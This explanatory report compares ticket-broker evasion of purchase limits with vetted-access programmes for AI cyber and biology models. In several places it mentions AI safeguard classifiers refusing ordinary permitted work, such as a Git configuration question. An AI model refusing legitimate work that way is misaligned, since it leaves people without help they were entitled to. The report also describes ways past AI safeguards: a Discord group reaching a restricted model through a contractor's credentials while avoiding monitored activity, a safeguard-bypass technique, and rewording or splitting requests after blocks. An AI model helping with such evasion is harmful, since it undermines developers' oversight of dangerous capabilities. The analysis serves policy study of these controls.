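In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, and three of its executives. The FTC alleges that in just over a year the company bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster, the largest American ticket seller, for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million. The FTC also alleges that it used thousands of accounts, including fictitious ones and others bought from third parties.

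The complaints let readers compare the number of tickets per account with the posted limit. The table also includes Elite Events, a Georgia broker that settled with the FTC in July 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations, and five brokers from the FTC's case against Ticketmaster. All the figures are allegations.

| Buyer and event | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account | Posted limit per event |
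|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group, one Taylor Swift concert | 49 | 273 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Elite Events, one Metallica concert | 75 | 277 | 3.7 | 6 |
| Five brokers, 2,594 events | 6,345 | 246,407 | 38.8 in total | Varied |

At both concerts, the average account stayed within the limit. The buyers-and-detection formula gives a minimum of 46 accounts for 273 tickets at six each, and Key Investment Group allegedly used 49. The third row shows a higher average per account only because it combines many events. The five brokers held an average of 95 tickets per event, which 16 accounts could buy under a six-ticket limit. An account buying six tickets per event would reach the average total of 38.8 in about seven events. A seller that checked each account separately might therefore find nothing wrong, even while five brokers collected almost a quarter of a million tickets.

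Accounts are also reusable. A recruit who buys cold medicine has to wait for the monthly limit to reset, but a ticket account gets a new allowance with every concert.

By September 2018, Ticketmaster had identified more than 3,100 accounts that Key Investment Group controlled, according to Meadowlands Media's summary of the complaint. Key Investment Group went on to create or obtain more than 13,000 accounts in all, and the purchases in the lawsuit began four years after Ticketmaster's discovery. If this is right, the accounts were easy to detect, but detection had few consequences. The *d* in the formula therefore has to mean the chance that somebody detects a buyer and then acts.

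Key Investment Group denies breaking the law, saying that it never used bots and that ticket limits apply to individuals, not companies. It argues that nearly every large company would be in violation under the FTC's reading, presumably because many of its employees buy tickets to the same events. Relix's *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations* adds that the company considers Ticketmaster's failure to stop it a form of approval. The argument about individuals resembles the claim by Sweet Leaf's lawyers that Colorado's cannabis limit applied to each transaction. It has some force when real employees buy for themselves, but much less when the customers are fictitious.

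In the latest reported rulings, from April 2026, a federal judge in Maryland let the case continue. The judge rejected the argument that the law applies only when bots are used, according to Koenig (2026, *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*). The court also allowed a constitutional challenge to the FTC's case to proceed.

Even a successful case may cost a broker little. The FTC announced that Elite Events agreed to a penalty of more than $10.7 million but has to pay only $300,000 because it cannot afford the rest. AJC reported that the company allegedly acquired more than 100,000 tickets, so the payment comes to less than $3 per ticket.

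### What the seller gains from bulk buyers

In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that Ticketmaster advertised strict limits while knowingly letting brokers exceed them, because it earns fees when brokers resell tickets on its platform. The figures for the five brokers come from an internal Ticketmaster review cited in the complaint.

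The FTC also quotes a senior executive as writing that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who break the limits. Ticketmaster provided software that let brokers manage tickets from many accounts in one place, and it could allegedly use that software to see which brokers were over the limit. In 2021 Ticketmaster decided against using an outside identity-verification service because, according to the complaint, the service was "too effective".

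A rough calculation shows why a seller might tolerate bulk buyers. In a small sample of events, GAO found that fees averaged 27% of the ticket price on the original sale and 31% on resale. Take a $100 ticket that sells out either way:

- If a fan buys it and goes to the concert, the fees come to $27.
- If a broker buys it and resells it on the same company's platform at the 49% markup found in New York, the resale adds $46, for a total of $73.
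- If only half of brokers' tickets return to that platform, the average is still about $50.

These numbers combine different years and samples, and the ticket company may have to share its fees with venues. But the incentive remains as long as the company handles some resales. A pharmacy also profits from selling an extra box of cold medicine, but it earns nothing when a broker resells the box.

Axios' *FTC sues Ticketmaster and Live Nation over ticket brokers and fees* (2025) reports the allegation that Ticketmaster collected $3.7 billion in resale fees from 2019 to 2024. That is more than it could have earned from reselling tickets bought in breach of its limits, since the sum appears to cover all resales, including those by fans who could not attend. But it leaves out the fees that brokers paid when they first bought their tickets.

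Ticketmaster also has reasons to control brokers. Bots contributed to the failure of its 2022 sale for Taylor Swift's tour, which led it to cancel the sale to the general public and drew severe criticism. In theory, it could also lose artists who want fans to pay face value, but the FTC says it handles ticketing for about 80% or more of major concert venues. In April 2026 a jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised that market, but Live Nation is contesting the verdict.

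Ticketmaster says it enforces its limits and is not liable for what brokers do (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). In a court filing that October, the companies said the FTC was targeting them "for not perfectly blocking all ticket purchase abuse" (Eslinger, 2026, *Live Nation Says FTC Twists BOTS Act To Target Ticketmaster*). This is a fair objection to judging a seller only by how many brokers get through. The internal documents matter more, because they could show whether Ticketmaster failed to stop the brokers or chose not to.

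On 28 September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, finding it plausible that Ticketmaster had not enforced its own policies, but did not decide whether the allegations were true. The companies then set out 12 defences, and on 19 November the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike out ten of them (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*). The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028 and Live Nation one in October 2028, so a verdict is probably well over a year away.

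### Remedies and their cost to honest buyers

Schneiderman recommended that ticket sellers enforce their per-person limits or admit that they do not. To enforce a per-person limit, a seller has to find out which accounts belong to the same person.

One way to enforce a per-customer limit is a verified-buyer queue, in which fans register before the sale and the seller admits only those whose identity it has checked. A personhood credential, which proves that an account belongs to a real and unique person without revealing who, could serve the same purpose. In 2018 GAO listed buyer verification among the tools the industry was using or exploring, but the listing does not show how well verification works. Ticketmaster's alleged "too effective" remark is more encouraging, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate, although the opposing side in a lawsuit chose the two-word quotation.

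Verification can remove invented customers, but brokers can still pay real people to buy tickets for them if the profit is large enough. Key Investment Group allegedly made $1,217,010 on 2,280 tickets for Taylor Swift's tour, according to Hypebot's *FTC says 379,776 concert tickets purchased illegally for resale*. That is about $534 a ticket, or $3,200 for an account that buys six, which leaves plenty to pay a recruit.

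Most tickets seem to be far less profitable. In October 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department sued REPS & Company, a California ticket broker, over its purchases since 2022. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits* reports that the company allegedly bought more than 18.5 million tickets and made at least $120.8 million in profit. At about $6.50 a ticket, the profit on six tickets would be only $39. Few people would register, prove their identity and buy tickets for a broker in return for a share of that. Verification could therefore make much of the ordinary trade unprofitable, while brokers could still profit from the most popular concerts.

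Honest buyers would have to register in time and hand over more personal data, and the check would reject some of them by mistake. If a million fans registered and the check wrongly rejected 1% of them, 10,000 would lose their chance to buy.

An identity-bound ticket goes further by carrying the buyer's name, which venue staff compare with photo ID. This moves the check from purchase to use, where a proxy buyer is no help unless they also turn up. Venues can do this because everyone has to pass through a door at a known time, whereas a pharmacist has no similar chance to see who uses a medicine.

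GAO concluded that nontransferable tickets let more people buy at face value, which is the most direct support for any of these remedies. It also found drawbacks. Fans who fall ill cannot sell their tickets, everyone has to bring ID, and economists object that tickets cannot pass to the people who value them most. Consumer groups, including the National Consumers League, have asked the FTC to address restrictions on transfers. At least three states limit the use of nontransferable tickets, including New York, despite its attorney general's findings on bulk buying.

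An organiser could reduce these costs by taking tickets back and selling them to other fans at face value. If 5% of the audience at a full 20,000-seat arena had to cancel, this would keep 1,000 seats from going empty. But a seller that earns fees on marked-up resales has less reason to offer face-value returns.

Resale price caps are meant to remove the broker's profit without requiring anyone to prove their identity. Several states have them, but GAO cites state government studies that found them generally ineffective because they are hard to enforce. A cap would do most fans little harm. At a 2016 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2017), Senator Jerry Moran cited an estimate by StubHub that half of the tickets on its resale site sold for less than face value, though StubHub has an interest in making resale look cheap.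 A cap at face value would not affect those sales. Among honest buyers, it would mainly hurt people who decide late and would willingly pay more.

Performers could also remove the resale profit by charging market prices. They would then need no limits or identity checks, but fans would lose the cheap tickets that the limits were meant to spread among them.

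## Vetted access to AI cyber capabilities

A company whose AI model can help break into computer systems needs to know what each customer plans to do with it, as well as whether two accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, therefore review customers who want more access. Their generally available models block most hazardous cyber work, and customers who pass the review face fewer blocks.

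### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to break in, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Both defenders and attackers look for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may have written the code and want to repair it, or may have copied it from a company they plan to attack. A request for an exploit is more suspicious but still ambiguous, because security teams write exploits to check that a flaw is real.

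A safeguard classifier works from the text of requests and answers, so the developer has to decide how much ambiguous work to block. Strict settings block some honest users' requests. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding tool about new configuration options in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and receiving an error message about prohibited cyber content. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

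Permits let a developer run the same model with strict classifiers for the public and relaxed ones for approved customers. According to OpenAI's help pages, an approved user of its coding app can turn on reduced refusals for a single request. The developer can also withdraw the extra capability later, because customers never receive a copy of the model, whereas a pharmacist cannot take back cold medicine after selling it.

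### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce interruptions, and a few organisations could use more permissive models by invitation. The programme is for work on systems that users own, operate or have permission to test.

In April OpenAI added tiers that required more proof. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI had trained further for cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios described this as a shift away from restricting what models can do, towards verifying who uses them.

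Trusted Access later became the approval system for Daybreak, a wider cyber-defence programme that OpenAI launched in May. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers of Daybreak and another specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red adds more advanced defensive work and offensive tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

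OpenAI has been more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model whose release it delayed in August because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. OpenAI's overview of the access levels lists Astra for general use under standard safeguards, but not among the models on which Daybreak Blue reduces refusals, which include two others from the GPT-6 family. Customers with Blue approval therefore seem to get relaxed safeguards only on less capable models.

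OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion measures usefulness rather than trustworthiness, and probably favours large security companies. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

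Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave roughly 50 organisations (by its later count) access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. That month it also started the first Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access and relaxed the safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models for approved security professionals.

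Glasswing grew in June by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, restricting Mythos could give defenders only a temporary advantage.

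In August Anthropic began letting customers of its scanning tool, Claude Security, use the newer Mythos 5 without direct access to it. The model could examine their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but customers could not give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model. *Asymmetry by Design* had proposed a similar arrangement for the most restricted tools. A straw purchaser gains much less from a scan than from an open conversation with the model, though anyone who managed to submit another company's code would still learn its flaws.

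Anthropic merged its two programmes on 6 October. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers, which all include Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 but differ in which requests the safeguards block. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier without a new review for the models they already use.

### The Cyber Verification Program as a permit system

The table summarises the current rules from the programme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

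| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work covered** | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| **Who may apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Evidence** | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of experience in security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and the tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
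| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved security tester gets no extra help with biology.

The requirement to explain why Red Team Access is not enough resembles the British rule for explosives precursors, under which officials refuse a licence if a safer product would do. Anthropic works with the US government to review each applicant for Specialized Access.

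**False applicants.** Individuals show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent client work. These checks go further than the European rules for business buyers of explosives precursors, under which a registered farm with a plausible use for the chemicals may qualify. A new shell company would probably fail the checks, but the credentials mainly prove skill, which a capable criminal group may also have.

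**Approved users who share access.** Seat limits reduce the number of people who could pass access on. For the two upper tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, and must run background checks. In Anthropic's developer console, administrators count towards the limit, and if an organisation exceeds the limit, all its users lose access until it is back within it.

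If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing access in a given year, the invented figure from the earlier example, a group of 75 has about a 7% chance of at least one leak that year, and a group of 25 has about a 2.5% chance. The limit reduces the risk much less across the whole programme. If about 200 Glasswing partners each filled 25 seats, 5,000 people would have access, and the chance that at least one of them shared it in a year would be over 99%. The cap is also set per account. A company with several accounts applies separately for each, so it may be able to get more seats in total, much as Sweet Leaf's customers could get more cannabis by returning for another transaction.

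The seat limits also do not restrict how much an approved person can do with the model. Smurfing is therefore less useful here than with cold medicine, because one willing user may be able to make all the requests an organiser needs.

**Stolen credentials.** An API key is a code that lets a program use a model without anyone logging in, so anyone who steals one can use the model too. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will allow no keys and will require multi-factor login that resists phishing. For the upper tiers, Anthropic's help page is inconsistent. The application instructions require organisations to replace keys every seven days, while the set-up instructions require them to turn keys off. Users in these tiers must also work on devices that their organisation controls. Applicants attest to such measures themselves, which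 is weaker than an inspection.

**Work for clients.** A security firm can easily become a proxy because clients pay it to use its tools for them. Approval therefore covers only an organisation's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review the results, and the client receives only the finished work. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for some defensive products that use the model in the background, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. Firms that serve clients without approval can lose their place in the programme.

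The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also explained why Anthropic might turn an organisation down, including the risk that the capabilities could be diverted or that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic takes particular care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These considerations resemble the American guidance for exporters, under which sellers should consider a product's final user as well as its buyer.

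**Misuse after approval.** Anthropic normally requires customers to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, and may narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. This is its main defence against someone who passes every check and then works for somebody else. But organisations that already had permission to use Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models without data retention can use the programme on the same terms for internal work. They may be among its most trusted customers, but a leak from one of them would be harder to investigate.

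### What the safeguards block at each tier

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of a model's ability to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Opus 5.5 tried each of ten challenges five times under each tier's safeguards, for 50 trials per tier. The table combines results from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

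| Access | Trials with a block | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The Red Team safeguards made no measurable difference on this test. They block some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware, but none of the ten challenges triggered a block. For much of the work in this tier, protection therefore depends on choosing the right customers and noticing misuse. A straw purchaser with a Red Team seat could give someone else nearly the model's full capability on tasks like these.

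The Defense Access results are more reassuring, since the safeguards interrupted 92% of the trials. But all four trials they didn't interrupt succeeded, which suggests that the score was low because of the safeguards rather than the model's ability. Someone who found a reliable way past the safeguards might do about as well as a Red Team user.

Anthropic said the results gave it confidence that it could share advanced cyber capabilities safely with more defenders. The test supports this for Defense Access, but tells us little about whether Red Team customers will use the model responsibly. It is also a small test that the developer ran on its own product. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Red Team success rate would run from about 54% to 79%, and for Defense Access from about 3% to 19%. Repeated attempts at the same challenge probably tend to succeed or fail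 together, so the real uncertainty is larger. (The 67.6% figure cannot be a simple count out of 50, so it probably comes from a different number of trials.)

A real attacker might also reword a request after each block or hide its purpose in a series of harmless-looking questions. Independent testers could better estimate how much protection Defense Access provides by trying both tactics on a wider range of tasks.

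### Leaks through approved parties

The best-known report of outsiders reaching a restricted model through an approved party is from April 2026, when a Discord group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview, partly by using a contractor's credentials. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The account is credible, but Anthropic did not confirm the leak. According to Tech Brew (2026), the company said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

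The current rules would make casual sharing of this kind harder. In the two upper tiers, a contractor would need to be on the approved team and use a device the organisation controls. But a contractor who met both conditions could still type in a friend's requests.

Monitoring for harmful requests might not have helped much either, since the group reportedly avoided cyber work during about two weeks of regular use. To catch such users, a developer would need other signs, such as an unfamiliar device or someone apparently working from two places at once.

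The small number of confirmed leaks is weak evidence that leaks are rare, because people who willingly share their access keep quiet about it, and a developer that discovers a leak may prefer not to publicise it.

### Who decides which defenders get access

Vetted access gives two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, considerable power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued in June that access to models had become a competitive advantage, alongside talent and data. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company denied access may lose customers to a rival with better tools, and the people it protects may be less safe.

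The first choices about who got access were also debatable. Tech Brew pointed out that the Discord group got access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it was not offering the model to US government agencies, though it was discussing access with them.

OpenAI presented its broader programme as an answer to this problem. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Yet OpenAI limited the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. An identity check open to everyone leaves less room for favouritism than invitations do, but OpenAI still decides who qualifies for the more permissive models.

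Anthropic replies that the restrictions are temporary. It said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need advanced cyber capabilities, but that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It has since broadened access. Defense Access is open to individuals, has no default seat limit, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. The objection remains stronger for the upper tiers, where independent researchers cannot apply and reviews take longer.

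Both companies also earn money from approved customers, which gives them a reason to approve more people. That may ease worries about favouritism, but it also tempts them to check customers less strictly, as Ticketmaster was tempted to do with brokers.

The case for giving selected defenders early access depends partly on how much they achieve with it. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total were rated critical or high severity. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times greater, but its figures come from only 33 partner reports, and the partners did not all classify their findings in the same way.

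Fixing the flaws has been much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports more than 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the vulnerabilities. The real share may be higher, because fewer than half of the partners said how many flaws they had patched.

Public records of the open-source work give a less favourable picture. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. By early November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard showed 37,966 findings. Garrity counted 5,276 valid, unique vulnerabilities in the accompanying public register, of which:

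- 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers but had no recorded fix;
- 193 were still waiting for disclosure;
- 217 had been fixed, or about 4%.

Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since September, when Garrity (2026) made an earlier count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The register may lag behind the actual repairs, since Anthropic did not update it from May until about the start of September. These numbers are consistent with the 129,000 total, which covers flaws that partners found in their own systems.

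Reports can also create work without improving security. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Anthropic has said it cannot validate findings fast enough, and in October it launched a free scanner that lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves.

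Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that month that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The programme has helped defenders find many flaws, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. If maintainers cannot fix flaws as fast as defenders find them, approving more people to search may achieve less than paying more people to make repairs.

### Whether the law requires tiers

The tiers appear to be company policy, since neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor Anthropic's programme rules cite a law that requires them. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, lists giving access only to vetted users as an example of a safety measure, but does not require it.

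Governments can still restrict access on other grounds. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, its new public model, and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic believed the order concerned a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. By late August the company was offering Mythos 5 again through Claude Security.

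The order sorted users by nationality instead of by purpose or skill, and it did not require tiers. It would have excluded many of the foreign defenders whom Anthropic had just invited into Glasswing. In its guide to the case, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A nationality check could let a developer keep serving eligible customers under a similar order, but an eligible citizen could pass it and then share the account with someone abroad.

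## Vetted access to AI tools for biology

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their cyber models on their own servers, so they can vet each customer, monitor use and withdraw access. Developers can do this for only some of the AI biology tools that could help someone cause harm, because researchers have published many of these tools for anyone to download.

### Language models and specialised tools

General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can explain a laboratory method, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. Specialised biological tools are trained on data such as protein sequences, and they design new molecules or predict how a molecule will behave. They are often small, and many come from academic groups that release them for free. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of a tool that predicts how readily a new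 virus spreads. Such a tool could guide vaccine development or help someone design a more dangerous variant.

Once a developer publishes a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers it learns in training), a skilled user can remove any built-in safeguards and share copies that nobody can recall. Developers therefore have to decide before release who gets access, and that decision often falls to a few academics with no compliance department. Carter and Butchello warn that groups with little money or high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even a simple registration process.

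Some developers combine open and restricted access. Anyone can use a hosted version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

The distinction between general models and specialised biology tools is becoming less clear. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reported that the company's general models could design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. An internal research model matched or beat specialised tools on many design tasks. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets, though specialised tools helped supply sequences and choose candidates. If general models keep improving at protein design, the rules for using them will also have to cover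 molecular design, which used to require a separate tool and the expertise to run it.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI offers vetted biologists three kinds of access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application form for using its mainline models. Only organisations can apply, and the person who fills in the form must be able to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research has to fit the institution's mission. The organisation must also confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who watches for misuse by insiders. If the organisation suspects misuse or unauthorised access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. If someone breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the organisation usually has to cover the cost.

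OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their planned work. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block requests related to weapons.

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life-sciences research. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced its launch in April for business customers in the United States, and OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), an applicant needs a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control who uses it. OpenAI also verifies the business of any applicant outside government.

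OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access, and customers can apply for either. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and comes with stricter monitoring. The Research tier includes the newest model and requires a further review. Both tiers cover only internal work by authorised staff, who may not share their credentials or build the model into a product for outsiders.

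Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that the newest model, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training. The two differ in what they will answer and who may use them. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. That works out to about 86% correct on the questions GPT-Rosalind-6 did not refuse and about 89% for Astra. These percentages are rough because the scores use the most common of 32 answers, but they suggest that the two models know about the same amount and that approved users mainly get fewer refusals.

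The gap may be wider in practice. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 doesn't have the real-time blocking that OpenAI uses on its widely available models, and OpenAI trained it not to refuse advanced biology questions, so vetting is the main safeguard. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also looks for misuse afterwards and can revoke access, but by then the user may have copied the answer.

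A model's own refusals can also change from one version to the next. SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version rarely refused one category of hazardous requests when its separate classifiers were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, which is a good reason to use more than one layer of safeguards.

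### Why approval goes to institutions

All three programmes approve only organisations, whereas Anthropic's lowest cyber tier also accepts individuals. As with cyber work, a developer cannot tell from a request what it is for, but an institution with biosafety oversight has people who review proposed experiments and can see what happens in the laboratory. It can also dismiss a researcher who breaks the rules.

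This shifts much of the work of finding straw purchasers from OpenAI to its customers. Customers are better placed to do it, but a customer may be careless or may itself be a front. Someone could register a biotechnology company for this purpose, much as the Oslo attacker registered a farm. A scientist with a real post and grant is even harder to screen out, because they already meet the criteria. Colleagues may notice nothing if that person uses the model alone and passes the answers to someone else.

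Approving only institutions also excludes independent researchers, and small laboratories may struggle to meet the requirements. OpenAI has tried to widen access. Its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access in October, but only laboratories at American universities can apply, and approval for one laboratory does not cover the rest of its university. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a separate scheme that sponsors developers of defences against biological threats and accepts applicants from any country.

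### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. The framework covers specialised biological tools and bases the conditions for access on a tool's risk and whether users receive a copy of the tool.

The risk level depends on how much a tool could help someone cause harm. It can be higher if the tool uses new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or makes predictions that work across many organisms. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at level 1, while a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments is at level 4.

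| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

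Hosting a tool lowers the requirement by one level, because the host can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place.

The developer establishes that a user is legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Users who must also give a reason for access show ID or join a call, and provide evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. If the access is for a specific project, the developer checks plans or funding documents and may contact a colleague who knows about the work. Contacting a colleague is probably the most useful check against a straw purchaser, who would need an accomplice or a real project as cover.

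The framework offers less protection once someone has downloaded a tool. Licences for tools at levels 3 and 4 should forbid further sharing, but someone who receives a leaked copy hasn't agreed to the licence. Carter and Butchello therefore suggest developers could keep the weights on protected servers that prevent copying.

Hosting services would do much of the daily work. They should apply clear and consistent criteria, keep tools usable over time and watch for misuse. The number and pattern of a user's queries alone could reveal unusual use, and the host could ask heavy users for more proof. It could also check whether requests are linked to dangerous pathogens and, if so, question the user or refuse. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of these methods are underdeveloped. They want funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, which would give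 small academic groups a reason to take part.

These tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over new or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. To address this, Carter and Butchello suggest making the criteria flexible. A reviewer could accept a reasonable explanation from someone without the usual credentials, although a dishonest applicant can also offer one. One expert they interviewed wanted a person to make these decisions instead of a machine. They also argue, convincingly, that hosting makes access fairer, since many laboratories lack the computers or skills to run a downloaded model. The framework draws on case studies and expert interviews, not on trials of how many false applicants the checks would catch.

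### Biosecurity Data Levels

Vetting users does not limit access to a model that someone else trains and gives away. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the training data instead. It divides biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
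|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern. This covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and environmental stability, in virus families likely to be able to cause animal pandemics |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans |
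| BDL-4 | Greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion than in known natural strains, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics |

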